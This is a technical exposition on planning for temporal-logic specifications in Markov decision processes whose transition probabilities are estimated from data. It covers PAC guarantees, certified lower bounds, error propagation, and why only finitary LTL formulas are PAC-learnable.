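# PAC and Bayesian bounds on temporal-logic satisfaction for policies planned on estimated Markov decision processes

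## Planning for a temporal specification on an estimated model

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a system in which a controller picks an action in each state, and the state and action determine a probability distribution over the next state. Researchers use MDPs to analyse robots, communication protocols and power management. They often express what the system should do as a *temporal specification*, a condition on the entire run of the system, such as never entering a failure state or returning to the charging station again and again. When the transition probabilities are known, a standard procedure computes the policy most likely to meet the specification and the exact probability that it does. Usually, though, the transition probabilities must be estimated from data. The same procedure can be run on the estimates, but it is then difficult to know how good the computed policy is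 in the real process and how accurate the computed probability is.

### Policies and formulas

An MDP has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may depend on the whole history or, if the policy is *memoryless*, only on the current state. In a given MDP, a policy determines the probability that the infinite run has a certain property.

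*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses a four-state MDP as its running example. A system has to carry out a task and can try either a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start, or a risky one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a failure state. If there is time for only one attempt, the risky procedure is better. Without a time limit, a policy that always takes the safe procedure never visits the failure state and succeeds with probability 1, because the chance of k setbacks in a row is 0.7^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

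*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, expresses conditions on infinite runs using facts about single states. Its operators are X ("at the next step"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). Reaching a goal is F goal, and avoiding failure is G ¬fail, where ¬ means "not". Visiting a station infinitely often is G F station, because at every step another visit still lies ahead. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write some classic control problems in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, and swinging up a pendulum and then holding it there is F G up.

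Each infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it. The *satisfaction probability* of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula, and the planner tries to maximize it.

### Planning when the probabilities are known

Fu and Topcu (2014) set out the standard method in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*. The method first translates the formula into an *automaton*, a finite machine that reads the run one state at a time and updates its own state at each step. For example, if a robot must visit stations a and b again and again, a suitable automaton has a state for "a is due", a state for "b is due", and a state that it enters whenever a round is complete. The run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters the round-complete state infinitely often. For LTL in general, Fu and Topcu use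 a *Rabin automaton*, which has pairs of state sets (J, K) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits J only finitely often and K infinitely often.

Next the planner combines the MDP with the automaton into a *product model*. Each product state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state, which records progress through the specification. The transition probabilities come from the MDP, and the automaton state updates deterministically. The best action can depend on progress. In a corridor between the two stations, for example, the robot should turn one way if a is due and the other way if b is due. A memoryless policy on the product is therefore a finite-memory policy on the original MDP.

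The planner then searches the product for *end components*. An end component is a set of states, with permitted actions for each, such that the permitted actions never lead out of the set and connect every state in it to every other. A policy that takes only permitted actions, and keeps trying all of them, stays in the component forever and visits each of its states infinitely often with probability 1. An end component is *accepting* if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from K and none from J. Once inside an accepting component, a policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1.

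What remains is to get there. The planner maximises the probability of reaching any accepting end component, and on arrival switches to the policy that stays inside. The maximal probabilities V(s) are 1 on the target states and elsewhere form the smallest non-negative solution of

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

A common way to solve this is *value iteration*, which starts with zero everywhere outside the target and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, so that the values increase towards the solution.

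It is enough to consider these components because, under any policy, a run settles in some end component with probability 1, and a run that settles in a non-accepting one violates the formula. The maximum satisfaction probability therefore equals the maximum probability that a run of the product eventually stays in an accepting end component, a result that *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states for all ω-regular specifications, including LTL. Fu and Topcu give an example with an eight-state MDP and the specification of visiting state q₃ infinitely often. The only accepting end component consists of q₃ and one of its actions. From the initial state, the best policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.22445, and all of the shortfall comes from runs that never reach q₃.

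According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the procedure's complexity is doubly exponential in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show how to build an MDP in Python, check its properties with Storm, a mature model checker, and extract the policy.

Some steps of this procedure depend little on the transition probabilities, which helps a planner who does not know them. The definition of an end component depends only on the MDP's *support*, or graph, which is the set of transitions with probability above zero. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) states that a set of states that is an end component for one choice of probabilities on a given support is an end component for every such choice. *What Are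 the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that when the objective is to reach a target, changing the probabilities inside an end component while keeping the support changes no state's value. A planner who knows the support therefore need only estimate the transitions that lead out.

LTL planning thus splits into a question about the support and a numerical question about reachability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) relies on this split in developing its learning theory for reachability alone. However, the answer can depend entirely on the support. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if each toss has any chance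 of heads, however small, and 0 if it has none, but no finite series of tails proves that heads is impossible.

### Estimated probabilities and three different values

Suppose now that P is unknown and the planner has a record of observed transitions. The natural estimate of P(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the system took a in s. The planner substitutes these estimates for the true probabilities and runs the same procedure. A transition that never occurred in the data gets an estimate of zero, so the estimated model can have the wrong support as well as the wrong probabilities.

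Let π be the policy the planner returns. Its *nominal value*, which the software reports, is its satisfaction probability on the estimated model. Its *true value*, V(π), is its satisfaction probability in the real process. The *best achievable true value*, V*, is the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve in the real process, so V(π) cannot exceed V*. The nominal value can be above or below either of them, but selection tends to push it up, because the planner picks the policy that scores best on the estimated model, and a high score is partly due to estimation errors in its favor.

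An example with ten fair coins shows the effect. The planner must choose one coin, and the specification is that its next toss shows heads. The planner estimates each coin's probability of heads from ten tosses and chooses the coin with the most heads. With probability about 0.85, at least one coin has shown seven or more heads. In that case the nominal value is at least 0.7. The true value is 0.5 for every coin, so the choice is optimal, but the nominal value overstates the probability of success by at least 0.2.

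### Two promises

A guarantee for π can compare V(π) with V*, or it can bound V(π) on its own. The comparison is the *PAC guarantee*, short for "probably approximately correct". In the version of Yang and colleagues, a learning method is PAC if for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1 it can gather enough samples that

V(π) ≥ V* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability is over the data, so δ is the chance of drawing a sample for which the guarantee fails. The method is called sample-efficient if the number of samples grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. This polynomial does not include the transition probabilities, and much of the theory depends on their absence.

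A *certified lower bound* for a single policy π is a number ℓ, computed from the data, such that V(π) ≥ ℓ with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy may come from any source, such as a planner or a human designer. Zero is always a valid bound, so a bound is useful only to the extent that it exceeds zero.

A near-optimality guarantee and a certified lower bound on the satisfaction probability can each hold without the other. Suppose a planner must choose one of ten coins to maximise the probability of heads. If the coins are known to be identical, every choice is optimal and the PAC guarantee holds with ε = 0 before any toss, but the probability of heads is still unknown. If the coins may differ, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses of one coin certify that its probability of heads is at least 0.65 at 95 per cent confidence, but that coin may be far from optimal, because an untested one might land heads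 99 times in 100. A user deciding whether to switch a system on will mostly care about the certificate, while a user who must run some policy in any case, and wants the best one, will care about near-optimality.

Papers use "certificate" and "PAC" for different guarantees. The "policy certificates" in Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far a policy falls short of the optimum. A policy with a small shortfall could succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten. Kueffner and colleagues use "PAC" for an estimate v within ε of V*, which describes the process rather than a particular policy. If a policy π is also near-optimal, with V(π) ≥ V* − ε, then V(π) ≥ v − 2ε, which is a certificate for π.

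The problem remains hard even when the policy is fixed in advance and only a certificate is required. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves that no method can certify from samples that a policy reaches a target with probability 1 if the number of samples depends only on the confidence and the size of the MDP. A transition necessary for the policy's progress may be so rare that it has not yet appeared in the data.

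### How the data arrive

With a *simulator*, also called a generative model, the planner can choose any state and action and receive a random next state. With *run access*, it can only start in the initial state, choose actions during the run, and reset. Yang and colleagues treat run access as a special case of simulator access, so whatever is impossible with a simulator is also impossible with runs. A method that works with a simulator, however, may need far more samples with run access. If even the best policy reaches some state in only one run out of a hundred, each visit takes about a hundred runs, compared with a single simulator query. Poor estimates at hard-to-reach states do limited harm, because a state that no policy reaches with probability above η can change the satisfaction probability from the initial state by at most η.

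The LTL method in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) needs a simulator, while the one in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) needs only runs. In a third setting, the planner has a fixed data set and cannot collect more. Kueffner and colleagues separate how the planner gets data from whether the planner knows the support. They call the setting a "grey box" if the planner knows the support and a "black box" if not. Access to a simulator does not turn a black box into a grey box, because a simulator only returns samples, and a transition it has never returned may still exist.

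### From samples to intervals

Nearly every bound on satisfaction begins with bounds on single transitions, and the usual tool is *Hoeffding's inequality*. Take n independent trials of an event with unknown probability p, and let p̂ be the observed frequency. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate the inequality with a die of unknown bias. If a face has not appeared in five throws and δ is 0.1, the formula gives √(ln 20 / 10) ≈ 0.55, so the probability of that face lies between 0 and 0.55. Other methods give tighter intervals. For example, Clopper-Pearson, which inverts the binomial distribution, lowers the upper end to 0.45.

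An MDP has many transitions, and the intervals for all of them must be correct at once. The *union bound* says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To be 90 per cent sure that the intervals for all six faces of the die are correct, one allows each an error probability of 0.1/6. Hoeffding's width after five throws then rises from 0.55 to √(ln 120 / 10) ≈ 0.69. For a fixed width, the number of samples needed per interval grows only logarithmically with the number of intervals. With a thousand transitions instead of one, and δ = 0.1 overall, each interval needs about 3.3 times as many samples. The result is an interval for every transition probability, and one can search within these intervals for the worst case. A Bayesian would instead compute a posterior distribution, which requires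 a prior.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size fixed beforehand. If a planner computes intervals, finds them too wide, gathers more data and computes them again, each attempt adds another chance of a wrong interval, so the planner has to spread δ over all the attempts. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods of this kind for MDPs did not account for this, which invalidates their correctness proofs. They propose intervals that remain valid at every point as the sample grows, which needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

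If the specification has a time limit, Hoeffding's inequality can certify a policy without a model. The fraction of successes in n runs up to the limit, minus the Hoeffding width, is a high-confidence lower bound on the satisfaction probability. This does not work for a specification with no time limit, such as G ¬fail, because a run that has not failed yet could still fail later, so no finite run can be counted as a success.

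### The exit example

A two-state process shows these difficulties together. The working state has a single action, which keeps the system working with probability 1 − p and moves it to an absorbing failure state with probability p. The specification is G ¬fail. This *exit example* simplifies an MDP that Perez and colleagues adapted from work by Alur and colleagues.

The automaton for G ¬fail has one state for "no failure yet" and one for "failed". The process's failure state already records this distinction, so the product adds no information. If p = 0, the working state is an accepting end component, and the satisfaction probability is 1. If p > 0, the action can lead out of the working state, so that state is not an end component. The only end component is then the failure state, which is not accepting, so the satisfaction probability is 0. This matches the direct calculation, in which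 the probability of still working after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero for every positive p.

Suppose the data consist of 1,000 trials in the working state without an exit. The estimate of p is then 0 and the nominal value is 1. If p is really 0.001, such data occur with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, but the true value is 0 because the specification has no time limit. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives p ≤ 0.043 and a calculation from the binomial distribution gives p ≤ 0.003. Both ranges contain positive values of p, so the data support no certified lower bound on the value above 0. The PAC guarantee holds trivially because there is only one action and therefore only one policy, which is optimal.

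Near-optimality is no longer automatic once the planner has a choice of actions. In the version of Perez and colleagues, the working state has two actions. Action a always keeps the system working, and action b exits with probability p. The best achievable true value is 1, which the planner gets by always choosing a. Until b has led to an exit in the data, the data for the two actions look alike, and a planner that always chooses b gets a satisfaction probability of 0. The first exit takes 1/p trials of b on average, and the planner does not know p.

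## Why small transition errors can change satisfaction completely

In the exit example, the satisfaction probability of G ¬fail is 1 if the exit probability p is 0, and 0 if p is positive. An error of one billionth in the planner's estimate of p can therefore cause an error of 1 in the satisfaction probability it computes.

### The jump at zero

With a time limit of n steps, the system survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which changes continuously with p. The table gives this probability for three values of p.

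| Steps | p = 0 | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| no limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a time limit n, the survival probability is 1 at p = 0 and initially falls with slope −n as p increases, so a longer time limit makes the fall steeper. With no time limit, the probability drops from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at every positive p. The order in which p goes to 0 and n goes to infinity matters, because the survival probability goes to 1 as p shrinks for a fixed n, but to 0 as n grows for a fixed positive p.

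The satisfaction probability can also jump upwards, as with the coin tossed until it shows heads. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives a two-state example in which the probability of visiting a state infinitely often jumps from 0 to 1. A planner that has not yet observed a rare transition may therefore greatly overestimate the probability of G ¬fail and greatly underestimate that of F goal, so there is no general rule for correcting the nominal value in a safe direction.

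A missing transition has little effect if the system soon leaves the state anyway. Suppose that a system moves from its current state to a goal with probability 0.5 per step, and that the planner has overlooked a further transition to a trap with probability 0.0001. The nominal probability of reaching the goal is 1, and the true one is about 0.9998. But in the exit example, the working state is an end component of the estimated model, so the system stays there until it takes the missing exit, however improbable that exit is at each step. Jumps in the satisfaction probability arise where a low-probability transition leads out of an end component in which the run would otherwise stay forever.

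The same problem arises when a model checker simplifies a model by merging *bisimilar* states, which have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each class of equivalent states. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a coin that always shows heads with one that shows tails with probability ε. The two coins are bisimilar at ε = 0, but at any positive ε only the second ever shows tails. Merging their states is therefore unsafe if ε = 0 is only an estimate.

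A planner can check an estimated model for some of these points. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a distance that bounds how much two states of a Markov chain can differ in the value of any formula of a quantitative logic, including the probability of reaching a given label. It proves a necessary and sufficient condition for this distance to be continuous in the transition probabilities, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm to check that condition. Two bisimilar states meet the condition exactly when their runs can be paired step by step so that, with probability 1, both arrive in the same state. After that, the runs have the same future, whatever the exact probabilities are. The test applies to pairs of states in a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes under a fixed policy. A planner can therefore use it to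 identify a risky merger of two states, but not to certify a policy's satisfaction probability.

### The ratio of two rare exits

A nominal value can be badly wrong even when the estimated support is right. Consider a state that the system leaves for a goal with probability a and for a trap with probability b, and otherwise keeps. Let V be the probability of ever reaching the goal. After one step the system is at the goal, in the trap or back where it began, so

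V = a + (1 − a − b) · V, which gives V = a / (a + b).

If a and b are both 0.001, then V is 0.5. If the estimates are 0.0015 and 0.0005, each is off by only 0.0005, but the nominal value is 0.75. The same errors would hardly matter if exits were common. With a and b both 0.5, these errors would move V from 0.5 to only 0.5005.

Only the ratio of a to b affects V. Multiplying both by the same factor changes how long the system takes to exit, but not where it ends up. The accuracy of V therefore depends on the relative error of each estimate. If each is correct to within a factor of 1.1, the ratio is correct to within a factor of 1.21, and V lies between 0.45 and 0.55 however rare the exits are.

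Estimating a rare event's probability to a given relative accuracy takes many trials. Each exit leads to the goal with probability V, so the planner can estimate V from the exits alone. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 exits are enough to estimate V to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. At two exits per thousand trials, collecting them takes about 370,000 trials. If both exit probabilities were ten times smaller, V would be the same but the planner would need ten times as many trials.

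The usual intervals for single transitions make this worse. After 370,000 trials, Hoeffding's interval for a extends 0.0022 on either side of the estimate, which is more than twice a itself. This interval and the one for b both include 0, so a worst-case calculation from them would allow any V between 0 and 1, although the recorded exits are enough to estimate V fairly well. Hoeffding's inequality controls absolute error and does not account for the smaller variance in counts of rare events.

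The rare-exit example is related to the jump at zero. When a = b = 0, the state is an end component without the goal, so V is 0. Arbitrarily close to that point, V takes every value from 0 to 1, because a and b can be tiny in any ratio. An estimated model with rare exits may have the right support and still be so close to the jump that ordinary estimation errors move V across much of its range.

### How much one error counts

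It is possible to calculate exactly what an error in a single state does. Let P be the original transition probabilities from that state under a fixed policy, P′ the changed ones, and V and V′ the satisfaction probabilities from the state before and after the change. Suppose that, under P′, the system visits the state m times on average and eventually leaves it for good. If the state's successors keep their old values, apart from any effect of returning to it, then

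V′ − V = m · Σ (P′(s′) − P(s′)) · V(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

The sum is the change in satisfaction probability from using the wrong transition probabilities for one step, and the system uses them m times on average. In the rare-exit example, the system spends an average of 500 steps in the state. Moving 0.0005 of probability from the trap, where V is 0, to the goal, where V is 1, adds 0.0005 to the satisfaction probability per step. Over 500 steps, this adds 0.25 and raises the satisfaction probability from 0.5 to 0.75.

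The exit example follows the same formula. Raising the exit probability from 0 to p adds a loss of p at each step, and the system now stays for 1/p steps on average. The total loss is p · 1/p = 1 for every positive p, because a smaller p reduces the loss per step but lengthens the average stay in proportion.

The formula also shows why some errors do not matter. If all successors have the same value, the errors cancel because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the change. This is why the probabilities inside an end component do not affect the best chance of reaching a target. Bharadwaj, Le Roux and colleagues find further cases by examining the graph in *Reduction Techniques for Model Checking and Learning in MDPs*. For example, if the system is certain to reach a particular state t, the probabilities along the way do not affect its chance of success.

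Bharadwaj and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that, given the support, removes choices that cannot affect the maximum probability of reaching the target. In one 10 × 10 grid world, it reduced the number of state-action pairs to learn from 400 to 8. A learning algorithm with a near-optimality guarantee then needed about 730,000 steps instead of 11.7 million. The accuracy a planner needs therefore varies greatly from one transition to another, and the graph alone can show that many transitions are irrelevant.

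### Error propagation over a finite horizon

To bound the effect of errors in all states at once, fix a policy and a target set. Let V_t(s) be the true probability of reaching the target from state s within t steps, and V̂_t(s) the corresponding probability in the estimated model. Suppose that there are N possible next states and that each transition probability, P̂ in the estimate and P in reality, is off by at most α. For a state outside the target, the difference between the two values splits into two parts:

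V̂_t(s) − V_t(s) = Σ (P̂(s, s′) − P(s, s′)) · V_{t−1}(s′) + Σ P̂(s, s′) · (V̂_{t−1}(s′) − V_{t−1}(s′)).

The left-hand sum is the error from the current step. It has at most N terms, each no larger than α, because no value exceeds 1. The right-hand sum is an average of the errors over the remaining t − 1 steps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Each additional step therefore adds at most Nα. With no steps left the two values agree, and after T steps

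|V̂_T(s) − V_T(s)| ≤ NTα.

This is the *error-propagation lemma*, a version of the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning. Fu and Topcu adapted it to temporal specifications from work by Kearns and Singh and by Brafman and Tennenholtz. They prove it using mixed models that follow the estimated probabilities for the first i steps and the true ones afterwards. Moving the switching point by one step changes the result by at most Nα, and T such moves lead from the true model to the estimated one.

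In a product model, N is the number of states of the original MDP, because the next MDP state determines the next automaton state and a larger automaton adds no branches. A more complicated formula therefore does not by itself require more accurate estimates for a given T, although it may require a larger T.

The lemma holds for every policy, so it also bounds the loss from choosing the wrong one. The estimated model can overestimate the chosen policy's satisfaction probability by at most NTα and underestimate that of the best T-step policy by at most the same amount. The chosen policy's true satisfaction probability is therefore at most 2NTα below that of the best T-step policy.

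The bound grows in proportion to T and soon becomes useless. In the exit example with an estimate of 0 and a true p of 0.0001, N is 2 and α is 0.0001. Over 100 steps, the lemma bounds the error in the survival probability by 0.02, and the actual error is about 0.01. At 5,000 steps, the actual error is 0.39, but the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. A more careful proof could not remove the factor T, because the errors in this example add up step by step, and over short horizons their total is about half the bound.

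For any positive α, the bound becomes infinite as T goes to infinity. To use the lemma for a specification without a time limit, a planner needs a finite T by which satisfaction has very probably been decided, and several learning algorithms assume that such a T is available. In the rare-exit example, the system leaves the state within 1,500 steps with probability 0.95. With N = 3, an error bound of 0.05 over those 1,500 steps requires α to be about 0.00001, which is one per cent of each exit probability.

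The lemma also assumes that both models have the same target. Fu and Topcu therefore require the estimated model to have the same support as the true model, so that the accepting end components are the same in both. In the exit example, a planner that estimates p as 0 takes the working state as its target, although the true process has no accepting end component. Comparing the probabilities of reaching one fixed target does not detect this mistake.

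### Why discounted reward behaves differently

Much of reinforcement learning uses *discounted reward*, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ between 0 and 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the derivation above needs only one change. The planner multiplies everything after the current step by γ. The largest error d then satisfies d ≤ γ(Nα + d), so

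d ≤ Nα · γ / (1 − γ).

With discounting, the factor γ/(1 − γ) replaces T and equals 99 for γ = 0.99, however long the system runs. Solan (2000) notes in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* that the discounted value is continuous in the transition probabilities, while the undiscounted value can be discontinuous. Long-run average reward is as sensitive as a temporal specification. In the exit example, a reward of 1 for each working step has a long-run average of 1 at p = 0 and 0 at every positive p.

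With γ = 0.99, the scaled discounted value of the same reward is 1 at p = 0 and 0.99 at p = 0.0001. The value changes little, but it also barely reflects late failures, since all steps after the thousandth have a combined weight of about 0.00004. Raising γ to 0.999999 gives late failures more weight, but the value at p = 0.0001 then falls to about 0.01. A γ closer to 1 brings the discounted value closer to the original specification but makes it more sensitive to the transition probabilities. Perez and colleagues point out that discounted versions of LTL proposed by other researchers differ significantly in meaning from ordinary LTL.

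### Continuity when the support is right

If the estimate has the correct support, the satisfaction probability converges to its true value as the errors shrink. Solan proved the corresponding result for the long-run average value of two-player stochastic games, which include MDPs as the one-player case. Chatterjee extended it to *parity objectives*, which assign each state a number and require the smallest number that a run visits infinitely often to be even. Every LTL formula can be written as a parity objective on a suitable product model.

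Chatterjee also gives a numerical bound. Suppose that two product models have n states and the same support, and that each positive transition probability in one is within a factor of 1 + ρ of its counterpart in the other. Then their maximum satisfaction probabilities differ by at most

(1 + ρ)²ⁿ − 1.

ρ is a relative error. If every positive probability in both models is at least η, an absolute error of α gives a ρ of at most α/η. Chatterjee takes η from only one of the models, but this bound requires η to apply to both. For example, an error of 0.0005 that reduces a probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 changes it by a factor of 2, but taking η = 0.001 from the model with the larger probability would give a maximum factor of 1.5.

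The proof bounds the error without using the horizon. For a fixed memoryless policy, a discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each with nonnegative coefficients and degree at most n. The formula a/(a + b) also has this form. Changing each probability by a factor of at most 1 + ρ changes each polynomial by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)ⁿ, and so changes the ratio by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)²ⁿ. This bound does not depend on the discount factors, so it still holds as they go to 1 and the discounted values converge to the satisfaction probability.

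The bound can be much larger than the actual change. For the three states of the rare-exit example, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only if ρ is at most 1.6 per cent, but the error in V actually stays within 0.1 up to a ρ of about 22 per cent. Some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable, though. Chatterjee considers a random walk that starts in the middle of a line, n steps from either end, and stops at the ends. If steps in both directions are equally likely, the walk reaches each end with probability 0.5. If the probability of a step to the left is 0.5 + ε, the probability of ending on the left rises to about 0.5 + nε for small ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.60 when the ends are 10 steps away and 0.98 when they are 100 steps away. The small bias has a large effect, even though no transition is rare, because it acts many times before the walk ends.

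If a planner keeps sampling every action in every state, transitions that exist eventually appear in the data, and those that don't exist never do. With probability 1, the estimated support is therefore correct from some point on, and by continuity the nominal value converges to the best achievable true value. But the planner cannot tell from the data when the support has become correct. Even if it knows the support, it needs a lower bound on the positive probabilities to determine how accurate its estimates must be. In the rare-exit example, the tolerable absolute error shrinks in proportion to a and b, so no single accuracy is enough for all models with that support. This is one reason an impossibility theorem holds for sample sizes that do not depend on the transition probabilities.

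Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume the support is known, because a designer usually knows which variables an action can change even when the probabilities are uncertain. This is plausible for a protocol or a randomized program, whose code lists the possible outcomes. It is less convincing for a physical machine, because the designer may well leave out rare faults. As the exit example shows, omitting one fault can change the answer from 0 to 1.

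The continuity result also applies to one specification at a time. Fatmi and colleagues compare endless tosses of a fair coin with those of a coin slightly biased towards tails, which has the same support. Each tails gains a point and each heads loses one. With probability 1, the fair coin's score rises above and falls below every level infinitely often, while the biased coin's score goes to infinity. This is consistent with continuity because no finite automaton can keep an unlimited score, so LTL cannot express the difference. An automaton that stops counting at n points ahead or behind produces Chatterjee's random walk. A small enough bias makes little difference for any given n, but no positive bias is small enough for every n.

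For an MDP, continuity extends from values to policies. Chatterjee shows that a memoryless policy that is optimal in one product model is within ε of optimal in every model with the same support whose transition probabilities differ by at most

(η/2) · ((1 + ε/2)^(1/(2n)) − 1),

where η is the smallest positive probability in the model for which the policy is optimal. Two-player games in which both players act at once are harder. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, lists as an open problem, for long-run average payoffs, whether a single near-optimal strategy can work in all sufficiently close models that add no transitions. Solan's theorem shows that the values of such games converge, but the strategies that achieve them may have to change from one model to the next.

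## Which temporal specifications can be learned from finitely many samples

A planner can stop sampling with a guarantee only if it can calculate how many samples are enough from what it already knows. Yang and colleagues determined which LTL formulas allow this when the planner knows nothing about the transition probabilities.

### The definition and the theorem

In their definition, a formula is *PAC-learnable* if a single sample-efficient PAC method works for it in every MDP and for every way of labelling the states with the facts that appear in the formula. The number of samples N may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, with coefficients that may depend on the formula. The definition is otherwise permissive, since it does not limit computing time and allows the policy to use the whole history and the method to use a simulator.

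They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if there is a number of steps H such that any two infinite runs with the same first H states either both satisfy the formula or both violate it.

"Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary because the first 100 steps of a run determine whether it holds. F goal is not finitary, since a run that has missed the goal for a million steps may still reach it. Neither is G ¬fail, since a run that has avoided failure for that long may still fail. No finite prefix of a run can show that G F station is true or that it is false. Whether a formula is finitary depends on its meaning rather than its operators. For example, "G a or F ¬a" contains both G and F but is finitary because it is true of every run.

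### Two processes and one rare transition

The proof that other formulas are not learnable starts with F h, the specification of eventually reaching a state h. It uses two processes, M₁ and M₂, that start in a state g and have two permanent states, the goal h and a trap q. In g the planner chooses between actions a₁ and a₂, and either one keeps the process in g with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, in M₁, a₁ leads to h and a₂ leads to q, while M₂ swaps these destinations. The maximum probability of satisfying F h is 1 in both processes, because the planner can always choose the action that leads to h.

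No policy does well in both processes. As long as the run stays in g, M₁ and M₂ behave identically, so a policy π makes the same choices with the same probabilities in each. The run leaves g sooner or later with probability 1. If the last action before the exit is a₁, the run succeeds in M₁ and fails in M₂, and if it is a₂, the run fails in M₁ and succeeds in M₂. The true values of π in the two processes therefore satisfy

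V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1.

For ε below 1/2, a near-optimal policy needs a value above 1/2, so π can be near-optimal in at most one of them.

Suppose the N samples contain no exit from g. Such data are equally likely in M₁ and M₂, and the planner's choice of policy can depend only on the data. Given such data, its chances of returning a near-optimal policy in M₁ and in M₂ therefore add up to at most 1, so the chance is 1/2 or less in at least one of the processes.

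The probability of seeing no exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, since each sample from g shows one with probability p and samples from h or q never do. In the less favourable process the planner thus fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. The PAC guarantee allows at most δ, so

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. For small p it is close to ln(1/(2δ))/p, so it goes to infinity as p goes to 0, while ε, δ and the numbers of states (three) and actions (two) stay fixed. Therefore no function of these four quantities can give a number of samples that is sufficient for every p.

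The bound is also exact for this pair of processes. A planner that knows it is in M₁ or M₂ and takes all its samples from g can identify the process if it sees a single exit, and can toss a coin if it sees none. Its probability of failure is then exactly (1 − p)ᴺ/2.

Sampling until the first exit from g, instead of fixing N in advance, does not solve the problem. In M₁ and M₂ the planner would always choose correctly, after 1/p samples on average. But if neither action ever left g, it would never stop sampling, even though every policy would be optimal because h cannot be reached. The planner could instead stop after a million samples without an exit, but if p were one in a trillion, it would almost always stop before seeing an exit in M₁ and M₂ too, and would again have to guess.

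### From one formula to all the others

Yang and colleagues extend the argument with what they call *uncommittable words*. Such a word describes a run that takes some initial steps and then repeats the same sequence forever. Taking a particular detour after any number of repetitions would change whether the run satisfies the formula. The table gives an example for each of three formulas.

| Formula | Repeated forever | Verdict | Detour | Verdict after the detour |
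|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬fail | working | satisfied | permanent failure | violated |
| F goal | no goal | violated | a visit to the goal | satisfied |
| G F station | at the station | satisfied | never at the station again | violated |

We can build a new pair of processes from an uncommittable word. In each process, the run goes through the initial steps and then around a loop of states whose labels spell out the repeated sequence. At the end of each round, the planner chooses between two actions, each of which leaves the loop with probability p. One exit leads to states that continue the repetition forever, and the other leads to the detour. The two processes differ only in which action leads to which exit.

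A run leaves the loop with probability 1 and satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the favourable exit. Every policy's satisfaction probability is therefore its probability of reaching one particular state, as with F h, so the same lower bound on N applies. The formula determines how many states the processes need, so p can shrink while their size stays fixed.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. A formula is a *guarantee* formula if every satisfying run has a finite prefix that ensures satisfaction, as with F goal. It is a *safety* formula if every violating run has a finite prefix that ensures violation, as with G ¬fail. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas, so every non-finitary formula lacks at least one of these properties.

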